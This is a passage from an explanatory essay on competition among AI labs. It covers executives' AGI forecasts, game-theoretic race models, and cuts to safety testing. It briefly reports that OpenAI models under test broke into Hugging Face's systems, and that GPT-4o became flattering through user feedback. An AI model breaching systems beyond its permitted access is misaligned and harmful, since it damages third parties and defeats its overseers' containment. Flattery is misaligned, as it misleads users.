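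Google and its main rivals use AI to help develop their next models, which is recursive self-improvement in a broad sense, but Google has not achieved the stricter version, a loop that runs without people. Kavukcuoglu also has reasons to make the process sound impressive. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that investors' fears about this spending cut the company's value by half a trillion dollars in one day in October.

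Kavukcuoglu gave other reasons for the recovery, including Google's own chips, its research and the focus that Brin brought. Mint (2026) reports that Brin now works with researchers at Google's headquarters. Kavukcuoglu also said that strategy had not changed suddenly, and that much of the improvement came from bets DeepMind had made six or seven months before, in roughly April or May, around the time of the strike team and Brin's town hall. The August reorganisation therefore came too late to explain much of Gemini 4. It may have sped up the releases, but Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of the models when DeepMind made those bets.

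### Had Google left the race?

Before the reorganisation, Alberto offered a bolder explanation of Google's weak models. He suggested that Google had withdrawn from the race to automate AI research rather than lost it, because Hassabis did not think coding agents would lead to AGI and was steering the company towards world models. Google could afford this because its existing business can fund AI research for years, while OpenAI and Anthropic need AI to succeed to have a business at all. Alberto called this informed speculation and said Google would never confirm it.

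Google's conduct does not fit the hypothesis well. The company had already formed its strike team in April, with a co-founder and DeepMind's chief technology officer involved. By autumn it was behind OpenAI and Anthropic on coding agents but competing directly with them, using models based largely on choices made before Alberto wrote.

A narrower version may still be true of Hassabis, who could have doubted that coding agents would be enough for AGI and let others build them while he worked on science. This would explain his distance from Gemini, but so would a dislike of managing products. Only a clear statement from him that automated research was the wrong route could settle the question, but in 2025 he spoke in favour of pursuing existing methods and new ideas together.

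The autumn releases also weakened the case that Google had lost for good. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis said that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and put its chance of returning to the top at zero. Some of Gemini's researchers stuck the report to their desks as motivation, and Kavukcuoglu said in November that they now wanted a retraction. Google's third place on one index is short of the top, but much closer to it than SemiAnalysis's forecast suggested.

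Anthropic had made a related prediction in 2023, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Google narrowed the gap within months in 2026, when it should have widened if self-improvement already gave the leader such an advantage. That is evidence against a runaway lead so far, though a company with Google's chips and income is the competitor most likely to catch up, and the self-improvement loop Anthropic had in mind is not yet complete.

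## Do executives' forecasts of AGI follow their rivals' releases?

In January 2026 Hassabis said that AGI was five to ten years away, but by October he expected it in two to three. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released much stronger models between those dates, so he may have been reacting to them. But his co-founder Legg kept his forecast of 2028 through the releases of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI's leaders have made their boldest claims around OpenAI's own models rather than Google's.

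The table lists dated statements by Legg, Hassabis, Dean, Brin, Altman and Sutskever, and one DeepMind paper. The last column names a major release or result from another lab that came before each entry.

| Date | Who | Forecast | What it refers to | Major rival release or result beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Legg | 2025 to 2028 | Human-level AI | None (OpenAI did not exist) |
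| 2011 | Legg | 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028, 90 percent by 2050 | Human-level AI, "a rather vague term" | None |
| July 2017 | Sutskever, in private | "an actual chance" of AGI, in 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | AGI, undefined | DeepMind's AlphaGo, 2016 |
| October 2023 | Legg | 50 percent by 2028 | AI that can do what people can, without gaps | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 |
| April 2025 | DeepMind safety paper | Plausible by 2030 | AI equal to the top 1 percent of skilled adults at many non-physical tasks | OpenAI's GPT-4.5, February 2025 |
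| May 2025 | Brin | "Before" 2030 | AGI, undefined | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 |
| May 2025 | Hassabis | "Just after" 2030 | Everything the human brain's design allows | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 |
| October 2025 | Altman | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher, not AGI | Google's Gemini 2.5, March 2025 |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50 percent by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later | "Minimal AGI", which can do most people's usual cognitive tasks | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 |
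| Late 2025 | Altman | AGI has already "whooshed by" | AGI, which he called underdefined | Google's Gemini 3, November 2025 |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical skill | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| May and June 2026 | Hassabis | About 2030, give or take a year | AGI, not redefined | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| July 2026 | Altman | "in the singularity" | Machines speeding up their own development | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
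| August 2026 | Dean | No year | Automated machine learning experiments | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Legg | 50 percent by 2028 | Minimal AGI | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | The full cognitive range of the brain | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| About the end of November 2026 | Legg | 65 percent by 2028 | AGI, level unspecified | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, November 2026 |

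### Legg's 2028

The blogger Al Fin (2009) reported Legg's forecast in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* in December 2009, before Legg's 2011 interview, and gave a 90 percent interval of 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2011, Legg described the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. The mean is later than the mode because such a distribution has a long tail of late dates. That tail seems to have grown since 2009, while the centre stayed the same. If Legg split the remaining 10 percent evenly in 2009, he saw a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2036, but in the 2011 interview he allowed a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive by 2050.

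Kurzweil's book had persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). He thought this growth would give researchers a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use it all. These reasons had nothing to do with any particular lab. He still forecast 2028 when he explained them to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

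He also kept the date after a shorter-term forecast proved wrong. At the end of 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato fits this description fairly well, but it came out in 2022, more than two years late.

An unchanged date can hide a change of mind, though. Somebody who gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, and then watches the years pass without it, should lower that figure unless the evidence improves. Legg's 2011 answers put 10 percent of the probability before the end of 2018 and another 40 percent in the ten years after that. If the 40 percent is spread evenly, 38 percent of the total lies before the end of 2025. The chance of AGI by 2028, given that it had not come by then, would be

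(50 − 38) / (100 − 38) ≈ 19 percent

A differently shaped curve would give another number, but still one below 50 percent. In December 2025 Legg said 50 percent, so he had become much more confident than his earlier curve implied, and the success of large language models is the obvious reason. His forecast is good evidence that he doesn't revise the date whenever a competitor releases something, but much weaker evidence that fifteen years of other people's results didn't influence him.

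His definition may account for part of the difference. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now distinguishes minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which can also produce new scientific theories or symphonies. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would follow in about 2031 to 2034. In 2009 and 2011 he wrote of "roughly" human-level AI, which sounds more like minimal AGI, so he has probably kept the date and made the target clearer. If he meant full AGI, he has moved his forecast back by several years.

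Legg kept his estimate at 50 percent after Astra too. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times interview, adds that he thought it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived.

Inc. Russia reports that about ten weeks later he did raise his probability of AGI by 2028, from 50 to 65 percent. His odds went from even to about 1.9 to 1, the change that would follow from evidence about 1.9 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't.

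He did so after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with Claude, and the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of technical checks on 27 November, and the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not yet recognised Alpöge's. Physicists also published new theoretical work that month, which they had done with Astra.

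All of these results came from rivals' models, so this is the one point in 17 years when a rival's success could plausibly have changed Legg's forecast. However, Inc. Russia gives only the timing, and the results would be a slightly odd reason to change a forecast of minimal AGI, which has to do reliably what ordinary people do, and that doesn't include proving famous conjectures. Legg may have taken the results as a sign that progress in general was faster than he had thought, or he may have been responding to something inside Google.

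### Hassabis's two to three years

Hassabis has changed his forecast more often, and not always in the same direction. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, Kantrowitz asked him and Brin whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin said before, Hassabis said just after, and Brin accused him of "sandbagging", or deliberately promising too little. The two men may have been only a year or so apart, since Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reports that Brin chose a date just before 2030. VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance* nonetheless treats the exchange as a conflict between Brin's competitiveness and Hassabis's scientific caution.

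Hassabis and Brin worked for the same company and had much the same view of its unreleased models and its rivals' products, so their forecasts must have differed for some other reason. Hassabis may have been setting a harder test. He wanted a system that could do what Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie did with the same kind of brain. He also wanted it to be so consistent that a team of experts would need a couple of months to find an obvious hole, whereas one person could find one in existing systems within minutes. Brin named no test, but he said that Google fully intended Gemini to be "the very first AGI".

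In December 2025 Hassabis told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He gave the same range at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. He said that AGI would need to produce a theory like general relativity, invent a new genre of art and control a body as well as an athlete does, and that current systems were "nowhere near" this. About five months later, at Stanford, he said 2030, plus or minus a year. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about language models, compared the two statements and agreed with the one that put AGI further away. Marcus does not expect AGI this decade.

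The October forecast comes from a Wall Street Journal profile, which Mint republished as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Hassabis told the interviewer, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The profile compares his forecast of two to three years with the three to five he had expected earlier in 2026, but omits the five to ten he gave in January.

Hassabis does not seem to have moved his date closer by lowering his standard for AGI. In the profile he still describes it as a system with all of the brain's cognitive abilities, and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* mentions an "Einstein Test" he has proposed for it. In January, though, he also counted robots' physical skill as part of AGI and thought it was still far off. The profile mentions only cognition, so he may have dropped that requirement.

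Marcus's comparison exaggerates the trend because it begins at Hassabis's most cautious point. Hassabis's forecast at Stanford in 2026 was almost the same as the one he gave at Google's conference a year earlier, although GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos Preview had appeared in between. Only the October forecast, for AGI in 2028 or 2029, gives a clearly earlier date than the 2025 one, by about two years.

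It also reversed his position relative to Legg. In January, Hassabis's range of 2031 to 2036 was close to the dates Legg's reasoning implied for full AGI, so the two founders broadly agreed but used different terms. By October, Hassabis expected full AGI at about the date for which Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI.

Hassabis has said little about what changed his mind. In a May interview, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and that "we can see agents really happening now". In April he had told Y Combinator that models still could not learn continuously, remember well or reason consistently. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he also named compute as the biggest bottleneck that month. All of these problems remained in October. He may have thought the problems were shrinking,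 or become more confident that existing methods would solve them.

### OpenAI's changing vocabulary

Sutskever made his boldest forecast in a private email to Musk in 2017, before GPT-3. His public remark in 2019, that AGI might arrive within his lifetime, made him sound much more cautious than he was.

OpenAI's most definite public date is for an automated AI researcher, a narrower goal than AGI. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have one by March 2028. Within weeks, Google released Gemini 3 and OpenAI declared a code red, but OpenAI repeated the same date in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post.

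Altman has changed his definition of AGI more than his forecast of when it will arrive. Kantrowitz told Hassabis at Davos that Altman considered AGI underdefined and wished everyone could agree that it had "whooshed by", so that the discussion could move on to superintelligence. Hassabis replied that he was sure Altman did wish that, but that AGI should not become "a marketing term". Altman was probably using a looser definition than the Charter's economic one, since it would be an extraordinary claim that AI had already met the Charter's definition by the end of 2025. If so, his remarks do not imply that he expected any particular ability sooner.

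According to 凤凰网, Brockman went further after Astra's release and announced that "we have now entered the AGI era". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most labs use, also said that AGI had arrived. Legg replied that Astra could do some impressive things but did not, in his view, meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

"Singularity" is even harder to define. In May Hassabis said that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, and in July Altman said that we were in it. Musk has said much the same as Altman since January, according to Axios. Nobody has set a threshold, so we can't tell whether Altman was more optimistic than Hassabis or just used the term more loosely. Dean has stayed out of these arguments. When he left Google in August to automate machine learning experiments, he gave no year for AGI.

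### Releases, private models and persuasion

A rival's release can be a good reason to change a forecast. If someone believes that AGI needs a new idea before it can use language well, and another lab achieves this by making an existing design larger, they should expect AGI sooner. GPT-3 had something like this effect on Hassabis's opinion of language models, but he gave no comparable forecasts before and after it, so there is no evidence that it changed his date for AGI. Of the six executives, only Legg gave a probability both before and after GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and his stayed at 50 percent.

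The 2026 statements have the opposite problem, because so many strong models came out that year that any change of mind would have followed a rival's release, whatever caused it. Hassabis's October forecast came after Astra, but it also came only weeks after Google announced the first version of Gemini 4. Forecasts that stayed the same after a large release are more informative. Legg's did not change after Astra, and OpenAI kept its March 2028 target after Gemini 3. Those cases count against any simple rule that leaders' forecasts follow their rivals' releases.

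Leaders also see their own models months before anyone else. If these early results shape their forecasts, they should grow more confident shortly before their own lab's release, while their rivals should change only afterwards. Altman's timing fits the prediction about a lab's own leaders. Around the end of July, within weeks of his singularity remark, OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on Astra, which it said had solved or substantially advanced ten old problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The public could not use Astra until September. OpenAI's staff had reacted the same way to private results from the Dota program in 2018.

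The pattern is less clear at Google. Before his October forecast, Hassabis would have seen the AI-assisted gains in Gemini that Mathur describes. In May he already described "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive. But in January he had already seen Gemini 3, and presumably whatever Google was building next, and he still said AGI was five to ten years away.

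Some of what executives say is meant to influence other people. Hassabis told Axios in May that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare. He was explaining his language about the singularity, not his forecast date for AGI, but a nearer date has the same effect on an audience. In September, Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika began leading the DeepMind Institute, which studies how society should handle AGI. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the message at its launch was that AGI is close.

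Executives also have financial motives for their forecasts. Sutskever's 2017 forecast supported a request for hardware, and Altman has to persuade investors to pay for data centres so large that only something like AGI would justify them. Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻. Forecasts can also help to recruit and motivate staff. Musk's 10 percent estimate for DeepMind in 2016 was partly meant to make OpenAI's staff hurry.

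Commercial need seems a poor explanation for Hassabis's dates, though. He was cautious just after Gemini 3 had put Google ahead, when a chief executive who wanted to sell it could have said that AGI was near. He also gave similar figures to different audiences that spring. In April he said AGI was very likely within five years, in May he gave a news outlet a date of about 2030, and in June he told business students 2030, plus or minus a year. If he had been fitting his forecast to each audience, it would probably have varied more.

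The wish to persuade therefore explains executives' wording better than it explains the years they forecast. Nobody can later prove phrases like "whooshed by", "foothills" and "the AGI era" wrong, and the people who used them had something to gain from attention. The forecast years changed less, and when they did change, the speaker could usually point to real technical progress at their own lab or another. Seventeen rows of remarks from interviews, emails and conference stages are too few to show which lab's progress mattered more.

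### Forecasters outside the labs

Forecasts by people who do not run AI companies have not closely followed the releases either. These people saw the same releases, but they had no access to unreleased models and usually had less to gain from predicting an early date for AGI.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022, before and after GPT-3's release. The combined forecast of the 352 experts in the first survey gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. In the second survey, that date was only two years earlier, 2059.

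On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to 23 August 2028. Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos Preview came out in that period. The question requires a single system to pass a fixed list of tests, so forecasters may push the date back because nobody has run the tests, even if they think AI is improving quickly. The median for a more demanding question about the first general AI system was October 2032. Both figures predate Astra, so they don't reflect outsiders' responses to it.

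The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its standard for AGI is high, since AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

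Hassabis's definition is at least as strict as these forecasters', because he wants AI to match the best scientists and artists in history. Strictness therefore does not explain why his October date is almost twenty years earlier than the superforecasters'. He may know something from inside Google that they don't, or he may be too close to the work to judge it. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Hassabis's forecast will be easier to check because it runs out in October 2029.

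## Does competition make labs take more risk, and can they agree to slow down?

If AGI is two to three years away, as Hassabis said in October 2026, the labs have little time to learn how to make it safe. Competition may lead them to use that time badly, because a lab that spends an extra month on tests gives its rivals a month to catch up. Theorists have predicted when a race will make developers careless, and the conduct of Google and OpenAI gives some evidence on whether those predictions are right. In 2026, leaders of both companies proposed ways for the industry to slow down.

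### A race that the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, presents a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety, because its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

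A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the other team winning. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Musk thought in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, so his e was probably close to 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can finish first only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, which is also what winning would be worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

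s − D > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > D/e. While the leader's safety is above D/e, the follower has a reason to undercut it, and the leader then has a reason to cut its own safety in reply. The cuts stop when

s = D/e

If D/e is more than 1, the leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the leader is ahead by 0.4, its lead equals 40 percent of the speed a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. With e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With e = 0.5, it chooses s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. In the second case, the follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.4 to win. Winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.4 to it, while staying behind is already worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Halving the enmity therefore doubles the leader's safety,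 with both teams' ability to build AI unchanged.

Nobody can measure a real lab's lead on this scale, so the formula is useful mainly for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. Close races are dangerous under the formula, which puts the chance of disaster at 90 percent when the lead is 0.1 and enmity is full. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic overtook one another several times in 2025 and 2026, which suggests their leads were small.

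Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster in the model. If each team's capability is drawn at random from 0 to 1 and every team knows all the results, the average risk with full enmity is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. A single team would have nobody to race, so it could take every safety precaution. Hassabis's single-project plan rests on the same reasoning, which counts against the OpenAI founders' argument that a second lab would be a useful counterweight to Google. But the model leaves out the harm an owner could do by building a safe AI and then misusing it, which is what the founders feared.

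Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information adds to the danger. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and capability varies twice as much as before, so that it matters more than skipping precautions. By their formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. It is 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether skipping precautions will win the race, but it knows that skipping them makes its own AI more dangerous. Google and OpenAI know a good deal about where they stand, because public rankings score every release and each company can try the other's models. Each knows much less about the other's unreleased models.

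### What the model leaves out

The race in the model ends when one team finishes, but real labs release a new AI model every few months. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They add that coming second can have advantages, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research and knows more about the market. A company that expects another chance to win has less reason to take risks now. Google, for example, was behind in early 2023 and again in mid-2026, and it recovered both times.

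That reassurance would no longer hold if recursive self-improvement let one lab take a permanent lead, because a single release might then decide the race. *To regulate or not* (2019), another theoretical study of an AI race, also found that the time needed to achieve supremacy is crucial, as are setbacks and penalties for unsafe behaviour.

The model also leaves out regulation, but it is easy to add. In the example with a lead of 0.4, a follower could beat a completely safe leader only by cutting its own safety below 0.6. If the law forbade that, the leader could take every precaution without losing. With a lead of 0.1, the legal minimum would have to be 0.9, so a close race needs strict rules.

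Actual rules are looser than this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Requirements to assess risks and disclose the results may make careless work more embarrassing, but they do not set a minimum level of safety that a regulator could check.

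The labs can also be wrong about who is ahead and by how much. Under full enmity, a leader that has a lead of 0.4 but believes it is 0.1 will choose s = 0.1, which needlessly raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 90 percent. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake while training GPT-3, when they hurried to beat a Google project that had never properly started. A lab that followed Musk's advice that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them would make the same mistake deliberately.

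Finally, this model of competition leaves out customers. In a competitive market, buyers can leave a company whose product fails, which is the main reason to think that rivalry might make AI safer. If two labs offer a bank AI models that are similarly good at writing software, the one that more reliably follows instructions and avoids deleting the bank's files should win the contract. Askell and colleagues accept that markets often work this way and that a company that sells unsafe products can lose its reputation or face lawsuits. Competition also limits monopoly, since a lab with no rivals could charge what it liked and its owners would have more power over everyone else.

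This answer works well for faults that customers notice. It is weaker when they cannot judge a product's safety, which Askell and colleagues think will often be true of AI, since even developers struggle to explain what a neural network will do. It is weaker still when the victims are not customers. Their example is Volkswagen's recall of more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a brake fault that could also have hurt pedestrians and other drivers. If an AI model helped somebody make a biological weapon, most of the people harmed would not be the lab's customers. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company is worth, so the threat of being sued would not make the company account for the full damage.

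Customers may even reward the wrong qualities in a model. Users whose choices helped train OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred flattering answers, and this made the model worse for some of them.

Competition has been compatible with safety in other industries. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to sell a treatment, yet they don't usually compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers have made failures expensive for the company responsible. AI companies faced weaker pressure from all three in 2019.

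### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues also asked when a lab should develop AI responsibly if it can't be sure that its rivals will. They considered two companies that each either take proper care or cut corners. A company's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | a | b |
| Company cuts corners | c | d |

If p is the probability that the rival takes care, the company should take care when

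p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose two companies each get a = 3 if both take care and d = 1 if both cut corners. If only one takes care, it gets b = 0 and its rival gets c = 4. Each company then gets one more point by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and get 1 instead of 3. Now suppose c falls from 4 to 2 because customers leave a careless company when a careful one is available. Taking care is then the better choice if a company thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that its rival will too. If b also rises from 0 to 0.5, because being the only careful company is less of a disadvantage, the chance only has to be above about 33 percent.

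A lab has more reason to cooperate if it trusts its rival, if both gain a lot from taking care, and if it loses little by being the only one to take care. It also helps if cheating brings little gain and if everyone suffers badly when nobody takes care. Close competitors find it harder to cooperate because each could take the lead by cheating. Askell and colleagues meant cooperation on safety only, and they expected labs to keep competing on research and products.

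They recommend openness as a way to build trust, while Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the risk. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different information in different circumstances. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make one choice and cannot make agreements, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can use what they learn to check that a promise has been kept, and to retaliate if it hasn't. A lab that wants cooperation would therefore do better to reveal its safety tests than its progress. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a test for dangerous abilities also shows what a model can do.

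Voluntary agreements between companies have a mixed history. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect one another. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that it has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and punish companies. The nuclear companies also had the advantage of mostly trying to run existing plants safely, whereas an AI lab that slows down may lose its place at the frontier.

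### Can talk of a race start one?

A lab's beliefs about its rivals matter in both models, so people may be able to make a race more dangerous just by talking about it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race and an actual race could each encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real changes, as companies competed for a limited pool of researchers and countries such as China announced plans for global leadership. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, argues that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely even if it is "a mere narrative".

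The inequality above shows how this could happen. Suppose two labs each take care as long as they think the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Both start with an estimate of 60 percent. Then a newspaper, an investor or a chief executive wrongly tells one lab that the other is racing. That lab's estimate falls to 40 percent, and it starts to cut corners. The other lab notices and does the same, which makes the report true.

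Most recent writing on this is about countries. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on essays published in 2026 by the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge. The contributors thought the idea of an AI arms race could become self-fulfilling whether or not it was accurate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. An article in Lawfare objects that the race metaphor makes most readers think of a finish line, like the one in the space race.

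These arguments apply less neatly to Google and OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the US-China race is largely a fiction but that there is a real race to AGI, mostly between companies based in the United States. Google and OpenAI do compete, selling rival products and hiring each other's staff, though talk of a race may have made the competition more intense. OpenAI's founders acted on a belief that Google was close to controlling AGI, and by Musk's own account in 2026, the lab they built in response sped up the race. But nobody can observe what Google would have done without OpenAI, so the case that talk of a race was self-fulfilling depends more on reasoning than on measurement.

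*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the argument that a country had better win the race if its rivals are going to race anyway, which a lab might also make. It argues that racing adds so much to the risks that it is not in the interest of even the likely winner, and that countries can affect whether their opponents race through deterrence and offers of cooperation. Altman gave no weight to the possibility of influencing rivals when he first proposed OpenAI to Musk.

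### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days by April 2025, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds from the same report that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, while some now had less than a week. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help create biological weapons, and one tester called the change "reckless". City AM links the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

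Shorter tests are not always worse. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after Semafor's article, OpenAI explained that new reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had built automated tests that could keep up, and its experts still carried out slower "deep dives". A few days may be enough to check a small revision to a model testers know well, but are less likely to be enough for a new model, because testers first have to work out which dangerous abilities to look for.

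Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some testers said they were still getting days rather than weeks to study a model before release. It does not name the labs. Larger tests also needed so much compute that they were becoming too expensive. In the same month, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A longer test would not necessarily have prevented this, because the attack happened during the test, so OpenAI needed better ways to contain its models as well as more time.

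Rivalry seems to have caused some of the hurry. During the code red over Gemini 3, OpenAI's executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2. But the employees may have been more worried about quality than danger. Customers and investors also like frequent releases, so companies would make some of them even without a close competitor.

The clearest evidence from Google is its decision in early 2023, after ChatGPT, to accept more risk in some products. Google also delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro under heavy pressure in 2026, but reportedly because the model trailed its rivals at coding, so the delay is weak evidence of how much Google would give up for safety. It does show that a race doesn't always favour an early release, since a company that wants to be seen as the leader may wait if its model would look second-rate.

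OpenAI's written policy takes the effect of rivals into account. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out what the company must do before it releases or continues to develop a dangerous model. The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase existing risks of such harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing one. A "Critical" model could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards.

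In the April update, OpenAI also says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

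OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, refusing to release a similar one prevents little extra harm, and customers may move to the less careful developer. But the clause makes one lab's carelessness a reason for another to be less careful, which is how the safety cuts in *Racing to the Precipice* begin. The final condition limits the damage, because two labs that each promised to stay safer than the other could not keep undercutting each other. If OpenAI honours the condition, its safeguards could fall towards those of the least careful developer with a dangerous model, but no lower, and that developer might be very careless.

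The requirement to acknowledge a change publicly is also useful, because other labs and governments would know when OpenAI had relaxed its rules. Without it, they might find out only from a leak or an accident.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and help it instead. The promise would typically apply once that project had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years.

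In the two-team model, the leader cuts corners because the follower might overtake it. If the follower credibly promises to stand aside for a careful leader, the leader can take every precaution and still win. The promise also gives the leader a reason to be careful, because it does not apply to a reckless one. Askell and colleagues quote the pledge as a response to the dangers of a race between close competitors.

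But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether the promise applied. It would have to judge that a competitor shared its values and cared enough about safety, and its founders had started the company because they did not trust Google and Hassabis with AGI. OpenAI would also have a strong motive to find a rival unsuitable, because it could lose its business by helping. And the rival would go on racing unless it believed in advance that OpenAI would keep its word.

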